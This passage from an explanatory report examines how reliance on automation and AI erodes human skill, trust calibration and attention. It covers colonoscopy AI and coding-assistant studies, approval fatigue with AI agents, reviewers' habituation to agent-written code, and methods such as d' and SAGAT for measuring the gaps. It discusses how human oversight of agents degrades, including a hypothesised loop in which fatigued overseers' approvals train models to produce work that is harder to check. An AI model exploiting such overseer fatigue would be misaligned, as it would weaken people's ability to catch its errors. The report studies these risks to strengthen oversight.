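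It is more plausible that the doctors changed how they looked at the screen. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less when the AI was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software's marks may search less actively on days without them. This habit would be closer to complacency than to a skill gap, and it might disappear quickly once the AI was gone.

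### What happens after the AI is removed

Pedersen and colleagues' own study partly tests this. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require laboratory analysis.

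| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in the Polish study may fade once doctors stop using AI, because the Polish researchers measured unaided detection while the doctors were still using AI on other days.

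The Norwegian study has the most informative design of the three for lasting loss of skill, because it compares the same doctors before and after using AI. But it can't rule out a substantial loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Doctors who were still learning may have improved with time anyway, which would mask any harm from the AI.

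Other research adds little so far. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later got better results than those who trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish study.

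The Polish result isn't good evidence that experienced doctors permanently lose skill within months, though it does justify continuing to measure unaided detection. Even if AI caused the whole fall, using it could still be worthwhile. A clinic that gains 4 percentage points with AI, as the US facilities did, and loses 6 without it would find adenomas in more patients overall if it used AI in more than 60% of examinations. The loss would matter most to patients whose clinic no longer had the software.

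### Skills that never form

The Polish doctors learned their job decades before AI arrived. Someone who learns with AI may be more like Ben, the recruit at the methanol plant who never did the job by hand.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had used the language Python for at least a year. They all had to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once, and had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant, based on the model GPT-4o, that would write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on how Trio works, what pieces of code do and why some of them fail.

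The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for half an hour's work. The paper also reports it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than the 17 in the summary. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was not statistically significant. Everyone in the AI group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second.

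The gap was largest on the questions about finding faults. People who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. If they are right, using AI removed the practice most useful for checking its work later. The comparison between types of question was exploratory, though, so it needs repeating.

How people used the AI seems to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

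| What people did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
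| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People chose their own pattern, and some groups are very small. Those who asked good questions may already have been more curious or better programmers, so the table doesn't show that telling people to ask questions would raise their scores.

### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied simpler tasks with far more people. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. The AI group had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the answers. After about 10 minutes, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. They could skip a problem, and wrong answers did not reduce their pay.

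| Experiment | People analysed | Problems solved alone (AI group / others) | Difference in standard deviations | Problems skipped (AI group / others) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 0.20 | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 0.42 | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers left out people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The difference in problems solved then shrank by more than half, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

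In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. Those participants solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for people who never had the AI. The two kinds of AI user had done about equally well on the pretest, but they had chosen how to use the AI, so differences in motivation could explain part of the result.

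These experiments provide good evidence that using AI can reduce people's unaided performance soon afterwards, but they don't show that anyone lost a skill. The people without AI were more warmed up, because they had just practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems while many in the AI group had copied the answers. Some people in the AI group may also have resented losing the assistant and stopped trying, especially as their pay didn't depend on how well they did.

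Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it accumulates with daily use. Anthropic likewise cautions that a quiz taken immediately after a task may not predict long-term skill. Extrapolating from a 10-minute effect to years of work would be a mistake, because people might lose much more, or they might adjust as soon as they have to work alone again.

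### Approval fatigue

The participants in these experiments asked an assistant for help. People who use AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps by themselves, have a job more like a control-room operator's. An agent that writes software may edit files, run programs and fix its own errors while its user watches or does something else. Many agents pause for the user's approval before certain actions.

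A user who has approved dozens of harmless requests may stop reading them. This is called approval fatigue, and it resembles what may have happened to the Citigroup trader who dismissed a list of 711 warnings. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. A user who reads each request for 30 seconds would spend an hour and 40 minutes a day to catch about one harmful request a week. That probably isn't worthwhile if the agent would delete a file it can easily recreate, but it is if the agent would delete a customer database.

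Moray's point that rare checking can be sensible therefore applies here. To test for fatigue, researchers would have to plant harmful requests early and late in a session and see whether people catch fewer of the later ones.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". People have to supervise agents as they run because agents can take costly or irreversible actions, and nobody can test every sequence of steps in advance. Supervising them well requires attention, an understanding of the agent's goal, and enough expertise to judge each step. But agents produce too much material, too quickly, for people to review, so people fall back on shortcuts. Because the agent does the work, people also get less of the practice that maintains their expertise.

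They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions to them. If tired or unskilled overseers approve bad work and developers treat that approval as a sign of quality, the next model may learn to produce more such work, which would be even harder to oversee.

The argument combines a short-term problem, inattention, with a long-term one, lost expertise. Inattention after a day of approvals may disappear overnight, while lost expertise can take months to rebuild. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for the short-term problem is users' own accounts and research on experienced programmers, who assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. For the long-term problem, they rely largely on studies of people who used AI or older automation to do a task, and extend the results to people who oversee agents.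 The extension is reasonable, but the feedback loop is still a hypothesis, because this is a position paper with no new measurements of whether overseers get worse over time.

### Errors that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people catch an agent's mistakes. Its 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it contained an error that made the automatic tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, the researchers had planted an error that the tests didn't catch. They had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

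One task was to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds. The faulty code ignored the refunds. Running the example provided would not reveal this, but anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance wasn't zero.

Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had usable results. Few of them had simply trusted the tests. In 65 of the 71 cases, they made at least one further check, but many of the checks could not have exposed the error:

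| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the error in another way | 2 |

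Like the second officer of the *Royal Majesty*, participants in five cases perceived the evidence but did not understand what it meant.

Participants were usually confident in the code even when the error remained, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such cases. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but they fit the concern that people who never learn to program will struggle to check an agent that programs for them.

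Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether a visible failure made people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task came immediately after one with failed tests, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure briefly renews attention and that a single success may be enough to undo this effect.

This is a weak basis for a general rule. Only six people had the correct task in between, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with participants fixing 8% of the errors in one and 75% in another. Fading attention also doesn't fully explain the result. Participants who met a hidden error before a visible failure fixed it about 40% of the time. If the effect of the failure had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about 40% instead of dropping to 9%.

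Participants improved over the session, fixing 28% of hidden errors in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. They had seen their results in between, and some said this made them check more carefully. Tiredness evidently didn't outweigh what they had learned. But the session was short and the agent made its edits without asking permission, so the study doesn't test approval fatigue. No one checked code written by a person, so the study also can't show whether people are worse at catching an agent's errors than a colleague's.

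### What is new about AI

AI changes more often and more broadly than older automation. An update to a pressure controller affects one job, and an engineer can usually list what is different. A new release of a general-purpose AI model can change how well it does thousands of tasks, and even its developers can't list all the changes. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such models have abilities nobody programmed or anticipated, and that these abilities are unreliable and fail in new ways. A user's experience with one version may therefore be a poor guide to the next, even if the new one is better on average.

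None of these experiments measured how people adjust to a new release, because none changed the model partway through.

There is more evidence that fluency can hide errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a polished style or the presence of citations as a sign that an AI's answer was accurate. A person's clumsy mistake often comes with other signs of trouble, such as hesitation or bad grammar, but an AI's mistake may not. The hidden errors in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were in plausible code, but the study did not compare it with code that looked less polished, so it did not measure the effect of fluency itself. Systems without AI can also make errors look convincing, as when the *Royal Majesty*'s map moved smoothly while showing the wrong position.

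How much work one person oversees may matter most. In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Someone who had to approve 100 such pieces of code in an eight-hour day would have less than five minutes for each. The extra time may not be why participants succeeded, since finding and fixing an error itself takes time. But even a skilled person has little chance of doing both in five minutes. Dissanayake and colleagues gave their participants one task at a time, so how much worse people do with many agents at once remains to be measured.

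## How can the gaps be measured?

AccComp didn't find out what its accountants could no longer do until it had removed their software, and the FAA had no figures on how often pilots flew by hand. Both could have run tests earlier. Skill is the simplest to test, because answers are right or wrong. Testing trust requires measuring the system as well as the person, and awareness has to be tested while people are in the middle of their work.

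### Testing people without the automation

To find out how well people would check work if an automated checker failed, an organisation has to test them without it. Gan and Gan recommend starting with the kind of error that people must catch and the information they would still have during a failure. Reviewers then judge cases they have never seen, some with the error and some without, for which other people have already established the right answers.

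The test needs correct cases because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. It therefore records two figures: the hit rate, which is the share of errors people catch, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct items they wrongly reject. The sensitivity index, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", combines them:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

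The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal distribution, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(90%) is 1.282 and *z*(5%) is −1.645. Someone who can't tell errors from correct work rejects both equally often, so their d' is zero.

In one of Gan and Gan's examples, a team without its checker catches 50% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct work. Its d' is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. To catch 90% of errors while still wrongly rejecting 5% of correct work, it would need a d' of 2.926 (1.282 + 1.645, before rounding). If the job requires catching 90%, the team's skill gap is the difference between the two d' values.

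The gap is wider than it looks, because in Gan and Gan's model the square of d' grows in proportion to skill. The team's d' squared is 2.71. People without specialist training would get 0.25, so the team's training and practice account for 2.46. Catching 90% of errors would take 8.31, or 3.4 times as much.

A single test gives only a rough estimate of d'. With 100 faulty cases and 100 correct ones, the standard error of this team's d' is about 0.25, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.1. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the team could therefore be catching between 31% and 69% of errors. Most of the uncertainty comes from the correct cases, because people reject so few of them. Using 400 correct cases reduces the standard error to 0.16.

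That is precise enough to show that the team falls short of 90%, but not to show that it is getting worse. In the simulation described earlier, skill shrinks by 15% per period, which would take the team from 2.46 to 2.09. The standard error on this scale is about 0.8, so a fall of 0.37 is too small to distinguish from random variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, an organisation would need about 75 times as many cases in each test, or would have to pool results from about 75 people whose skill was fading at the same rate.

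Waiting longer between tests helps more. After six periods without practice, the team's skill would have dropped from 2.46 to 0.93. The share of skill retained each period, *q* in the retention equation, is then the sixth root of 0.93 ÷ 2.46, or 0.85. If people have practised between tests, the organisation also needs records of how much, so that it can estimate statistically how much skill the practice added.

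Luck can distort this estimate. People who score well on the first test because they happened to get cases that suited them will tend to do worse on the second, even if they have forgotten nothing, and the reverse is true of people who were unlucky. Earlier scores therefore predict later ones less well than they would without luck, which makes *q* look too low. Gan and Gan's remedy is to split each test into two halves and score them separately. Luck in one half is unrelated to luck in the other, so a standard statistical technique can use one half to correct for the noise in the other.

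### Planting errors in real work

People who know they are being tested may try harder than usual. An organisation can avoid this by adding seeded errors (known errors in otherwise verified work) to the cases that people handle every day. Dissanayake and colleagues did this on a small scale by hiding errors in a coding agent's work.

Airports measure these gaps on a large scale by testing screeners, the security officers who check X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so a system called threat image projection occasionally inserts a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. The system records whether the screener reports the threat, and screeners often get feedback. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate have to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

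Screeners typically catch 80% to 90% of the planted threats, but they would probably catch fewer real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from a European airport where the average hit rate was 88%. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, float at an odd angle, or be somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

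Most of the unrealistic images showed trays of loose items such as shoes and laptops. Of the tray images, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% for bags and suitcases. An airport could make its test more realistic by planting more threats in bags, but it should still plant some in trays, because screeners might otherwise learn to pay trays less attention.

Screeners can also come to recognise the planted images. At this airport, the system had used each threat image in the study an average of about 376 times in a year. A screener who has seen the same pistol several times may recognise that picture without getting better at finding pistols.

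Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested professional screeners on prohibited items from their airport's training software and on items they had never seen. The screeners caught 79% of the familiar items and 58% of the new ones. All the screeners were tested on the same familiar and new items, so part of the difference may be because the new ones, which included an Asian combat knife, were harder to spot. Even so, a score based on familiar items could seriously overstate how well screeners would detect a new kind of weapon.

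The planted images are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats get through. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that screeners who do well on them also do well on a certification test. But the airport's score is a hit rate, so a screener can raise it just by sending more bags for a manual search.

In theory, d' solves this problem by taking false alarms into account. Sterchi and colleagues checked whether it does. In half of the test, they told screeners to work as they normally would. In the other half, they told them to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. The table gives the results for the 21 screeners who did flag more bags when told to be more cautious:

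| Instruction | Familiar items caught | New items caught | Harmless bags flagged | d' for familiar items | d' for new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work as usual | 79% | 58% | 9% | 2.25 | 1.63 |
| Be more cautious | 90% | 71% | 25% | 2.01 | 1.27 |

The screeners' d' fell, meaning that they became worse at telling threats from harmless objects. Caution should not have had this effect. They took longer over each bag, and eye tracking showed that they looked at the threats about as often as before.

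The likely reason is that d' assumes harmless bags differ from one another in how suspicious they look as much as bags with threats do. Threats probably differ more, since some are obvious and others nearly invisible. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting a second measure that allows for this:

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\left[z(\text{hit rate}) - s \cdot z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

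Here *s* is the spread of the harmless cases divided by the spread of the dangerous ones. If the spreads are equal, *s* is 1 and the formula gives d'. With an *s* of 0.6, the screeners' scores barely changed when they became more cautious. In a second experiment, with 122 screeners, *s* was about 0.54.

The choice of measure affects any plan to make up for lost skill by rejecting more work. Suppose Gan and Gan's team starts wrongly rejecting 20% of correct items instead of 5%. If d' is the right measure, the team will catch 79% of errors, up from 50%. If its errors vary as much as the threats in baggage, with an *s* of 0.6, it will catch only 69%. An organisation can find out which estimate is closer by asking people how confident they are in each answer, as Sterchi and colleagues did. At the very least, it should report hits and false alarms separately, so that a change in caution isn't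 mistaken for a change in skill.

### Why agreement is a poor measure of trust

Suppose an automated system gives the right answer in 90 of 100 cases, and an operator decides whether to accept each answer:

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| System right (90 cases) | 88 | 2 |
| System wrong (10 cases) | 7 | 3 |

The operator accepts 7 of the system's 10 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 70%, even though their overall agreement rate of 95% looks about right for a system that is 90% reliable. Their under-reliance rate, the share of right answers they reject, is only 2%. If they correct the three errors they catch, they end up with 91 right answers, just one more than if they had accepted everything.

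Two operators can both agree with a system 95% of the time but differ widely in how often they accept its wrong answers. If the system gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, an operator who accepts all the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones has an over-reliance rate of 50%, while one who accepts 85 right answers and all 10 wrong ones has a rate of 100%. Agreement becomes less informative as the system improves, because wrong answers make up a smaller share of the total.

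Over-reliance is also hard to measure when a system is rarely wrong. With only 10 wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for the operator's 70% runs from about 35% to 93%. Planting more wrong answers would narrow the interval, but the operator may notice that the system has become less reliable and check it more closely. A test spread over months can collect enough wrong answers without changing the system's apparent reliability much.

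A high over-reliance rate can mean that the operator trusts the system too much or that they can't recognise its errors. To find out which, the organisation can give them similar cases without the system's answers. An operator who solves 8 out of 10 such cases alone but accepts 7 out of 10 of the system's wrong answers has the skill but isn't using it. If they solve only 3 out of 10, they need training in the task itself.

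Gan and Gan describe a more exact version of this comparison for checkers. In their model, the squared d' of people using a checker should equal their own squared d' plus the checker's. In their example, the team has a squared d' of 2.71 without help, and its checker has 6.25. Together they should reach 8.96 and catch 91% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. If they reach only 6.25, they catch 80%, and the people add nothing to what the checker finds alone. They may be deferring to it or relying on the same evidence, such as a reference document with a mistake in it. Some of the shortfall can also arise because the checker reports only "pass" or "fail", so people can't tell a narrow pass from a clear one.

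Testing the checker separately can also reveal excess trust that develops without any change in operators' behaviour. If the checker's score falls on a sample of current work, it has become less reliable, perhaps because the work has changed. Operators who trust it as much as before now trust it too much.

### Asking people how much they trust a system

Many researchers use questionnaires instead. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers that tried to match people's trust to what a system could do. Sixteen studies used the Trust in Automation Scale, and others used many different scales, some with a single question.

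Unlike a record of behaviour, a questionnaire can show what someone thinks of a system before they have used it. But the answers are hard to compare with the system's reliability. If an operator rates their trust at 5 out of 7 and the system is right 90% of the time, those two numbers don't show whether 5 is too high.

In most of the papers, researchers avoided the problem by comparing groups. If people who used a reliable system reported more trust than people who used an unreliable one, the researchers treated trust as calibrated. But both groups could trust their system far too much and still show this difference. Other researchers calculated how closely trust followed changes in reliability. That is better, but someone whose trust collapses after every small decline in reliability will also score well.

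Eighteen papers compared people's behaviour with the best possible behaviour. In one experiment, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. They earned credit for both speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate how many images a participant should delegate. Under one set of conditions, delegating 18 images counted as too much trust and delegating 10 as too little.

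Behaviour is a better guide than questionnaires to what will happen when the system is wrong, but it can mislead about the reason. Wischnewski and colleagues note that people may delegate more just to reduce their workload. Questionnaires and behaviour can also disagree, as in the study with the dangerous vehicles, where people rated a more human-like system as more benevolent but relied on it no differently. Using both makes sense, because an operator who reports little trust in a system but still accepts its wrong answers probably needs more time rather than another warning.

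One of the studies found that ratings taken during the work reflected trust better than a single rating at the end. This fits other evidence in the review that the most recent events affect trust the most.

Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies. Only a few of the papers they reviewed tested experts, even for tasks that experts normally do, and only two concerned medicine. Researchers have reasonable methods for measuring trust but little idea what they would find if they used them with operators who have worked with the same system for years.

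### Catching people in the middle of their work

Situation awareness is harder to test because it changes from minute to minute. The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Operators work in a simulator, which freezes without warning and hides the displays. They then answer questions about the situation, and researchers compare their answers with what was happening.

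At the methanol plant, the questions might cover all three of Endsley's levels:

- What is the pressure in the tank? (perception)
- Is the nitrogen flow normal for this pumping rate? (understanding)
- How long will it be before the valve can't open any further? (foresight)

An operator who gets only the first one right is watching the display without following the process.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) brings together 14 reviews of such methods and explains how to run a SAGAT test. The first freeze should come at least three minutes into the scenario, and later ones at random, three to six minutes apart. Each should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. A scenario needs at least two or three freezes. Researchers should not add the scores for the three levels together, because a good score on perception could hide a poor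 one on foresight.

Few workplaces can stop work to question operators, so the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) asks them questions one at a time while they work, with the displays still visible. It records the speed and accuracy of their answers, on the theory that someone following the situation knows the answer or where to find it. Operators can put off a question until they have time for it. Moens and colleagues warn that the scores partly reflect how busy people are, and that in 6 of 15 studies the questions interfered with the work or added to it.

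Some organisations adapt the freeze method to real work or long exercises. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military exercise in which a questionnaire appeared on staff officers' screens at two set times each day. Fixed times are easier to organise, but people can prepare for them.

Eye tracking doesn't interrupt people, but it records only where they look. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* looked at their map often enough that they would have scored well on eye tracking while the ship was miles off course. Moens and colleagues report that only 4 of 10 studies found a significant correlation between eye movements and scores on SAGAT or a variant of it. Eye tracking is more useful for identifying what people never look at, such as the ship's Loran-C receiver.

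The easiest method is to ask operators after a task how aware they were of the situation. Their answers mostly reflect how confident they felt, and operators who did well tend to rate their awareness highly even if it was poor.

### Does awareness predict performance?

A test of awareness is useful to an organisation mainly if people who score better on it also handle problems better. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, concluded that SAGAT and SPAM both predict performance. The figures from that research imply a fairly strong average correlation of 0.46.

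Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, showed that this number is too high. Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. The typical study had 24 participants, and at that size a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to come close to significance, so weaker results were left out of the average. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations from 38 of the same papers, the average fell to 0.29.

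Even 0.29 may be too high. Fourteen of the papers mentioned a total of 139 further results without giving figures, often only to say that they weren't significant. In a broader analysis of 678 results from 77 papers, Bakdash (2021) found an average correlation of 0.26. Differences in awareness would then account for about 7% of the differences in performance. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, so awareness matters a good deal in some tasks and hardly at all in others. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer analysis of 87 studies, also reports a moderate positive association.

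The same criticism applies to the evidence that SAGAT can detect changes in awareness. According to Moens and colleagues, SAGAT detected an expected difference, such as one between experts and novices, in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended, while SPAM did so in 64% of studies. But Bakdash and colleagues note that Endsley counted a study as a success if at least one of its comparisons was significant. They calculate that a study of 24 people has a 41% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.29 in one comparison, but a 79% chance of detecting it in at least one of three. SAGAT is still the best-tested method, though nearly all the evidence for it comes from reviews by Endsley, who developed it.

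Awareness may still matter even if its average correlation with performance is weak. While automation works, an operator who has lost track of the process gets the same results as one who hasn't, so a study of routine work should find little connection. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* would have scored badly on awareness and well on performance for most of their voyage. A fairer test would measure awareness just before a failure and performance just after it. Until researchers do this more often, an organisation shouldn't assume that a display or course that improves awareness scores will also improve how its operators handle emergencies, so it has to measure both.

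### What the tests miss

Real errors are much rarer than errors in tests. Half the bags in Sterchi and colleagues' experiments contained a prohibited item, whereas a screener may work a whole career without seeing a bomb. When threats are rare, people more readily decide that nothing is there, so they miss more of them. A test full of errors therefore shows what people can do when they expect to find something. Seeded errors come closer to ordinary work, but they also make errors more common and keep people alert. If an airport stopped planting threats because its screeners were doing well, their performance might fall.

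The d' score does not account for speed. An operator who identifies a failed pressure controller after six minutes scores a hit, even if the tank can last only five. The screeners who were told to be more cautious caught more threats, but their median time for clearing a harmless bag rose from 5.9 to 9.5 seconds, which would produce a queue at a real checkpoint. A test can account for speed by counting late answers as misses. Stress is harder to reproduce because people taking a test know that something is coming. The crew of Air France 447 had all practised with unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but the exercise bore little resemblance to the real event.

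Individual scores also aren't enough to work out a team's score. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors will together catch 91% if their misses are independent, but only 70% if they miss the same errors. To find out how much their misses overlap, an organisation has to give both reviewers the same cases and compare their mistakes.

Measuring awareness involves a similar complication. Moens and colleagues distinguish between what a team knows in total and how much its members' knowledge overlaps. When the watch changed on the *Royal Majesty*, the two officers shared the same wrong belief about the ship's position. Performance may also not improve at a steady rate as team awareness improves. In *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) found a curved relationship between the two, which an ordinary correlation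 can understate.

Unfamiliar cases are probably the most serious omission, because they often make automation fail. If a checker fails because the work now includes cases its designers didn't plan for, the people who take over also face new kinds of error. For a screener, the relevant figure is then closer to the 58% for new items than to the 79% for familiar ones. An organisation can estimate this figure by having outsiders write new cases for every test, keeping those cases out of training and reporting the results separately. The score still covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

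## Can a growing gap be detected in ordinary operation?

Seeded errors and simulator sessions take time and money, so many organisations will test people rarely, if at all. In between, ordinary work leaves records that might reveal a loss of skill or attention. Each of them can also change for other reasons:

| Record | Possible warning | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of hands-on work | Fewer hours, so less practice | Operators practise in a simulator instead |
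| Override rate | A falling rate, because operators accept whatever the system proposes | The system has improved, or the cases have become easier |
| Review time | Shorter reviews of equally difficult work | Reviewers have become faster with experience or have better tools |
| Response to alarms | Slower responses, or none | More false alarms, too few staff, or tiredness late in a shift |
| Near misses | More of them, because operators catch problems later | More traffic, worse equipment, or staff who report more readily |
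| Staff reports | Complaints of rusty skills, confusion or workarounds | A recent incident, or a dispute with management |

Hours of hands-on work are the simplest measure to count and the closest to the cause of skill loss, so the FAA missed an obvious warning sign by having no figures on manual flying. But hours of practice are an imperfect measure of ability, because ten hours of flying by hand in calm weather may prepare a pilot less well than two in a storm.

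### What review logs reveal

Some experimental evidence supports using review time as a signal. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed a hidden error took longer and spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% for people who missed it. Typing speed and cursor speed made no difference, and neither eye movements nor heart measurements gave a reliable signal. A manager who monitors keystrokes could therefore mistake careful reading for idleness.

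Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes a field experiment in which 181 recruiters reviewed 44 CVs. Some recruiters received AI recommendations of randomly varied quality. Those with the better AI judged the applications less accurately, and they also spent less time on the CVs and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically.

Records from real work are harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 programmers over seven months as they wrote 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. They approved 30.1% of the code in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, their requests for changes fell by half and their comments by 22%.

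Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers got used to the agents' code and inspected it less. They point out that reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality or later defects.

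The median time between an agent submitting code and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Much of this was probably waiting time, so the increase does not show that reviewers became more careful. To measure review time, an organisation has to record when a reviewer opens the work as well as when they finish.

People may also approve more because they have changed how they supervise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, at a rate of 9% compared with 5% for new users. Some may have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble instead.

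Tiredness can also look like a lasting decline. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* covers 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. The study found that doctors with AI alerts detected adenomas in 49.9% of their first three patients of the day but 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. If a clinic moved more of its AI-assisted examinations to the afternoon, its monthly detection rate would fall even if no doctor had lost any skill.

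### What overrides can and can't show

Suppose a system errs in 2% of its decisions and reviewers catch half of the errors. Each decision then has a 1% chance of leading to an override. The chance of no overrides at all in 500 decisions is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$$

or about 0.7%. Zero overrides is therefore a warning that something has changed. If the reviewers now catch only one error in ten, the chance of no overrides rises to 37%. But if they still catch half and the system now errs in only 0.2% of decisions, it is 61%. The organisation has to test the system as well as the reviewers to find out which has changed. It also needs enough decisions, because even good reviewers would have a 37% chance of making no overrides in 100.

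A normal override rate doesn't prove that reviewers have good judgement. For example, if a system makes ten errors in 500 decisions, two reviewers who each override five decisions both have an override rate of 1%. If one overrides only errors, five errors remain. If the other picks decisions at random, they will on average correct 0.1 errors and spoil 4.9 correct decisions, leaving 14.8 errors, which is worse than having no reviewer.

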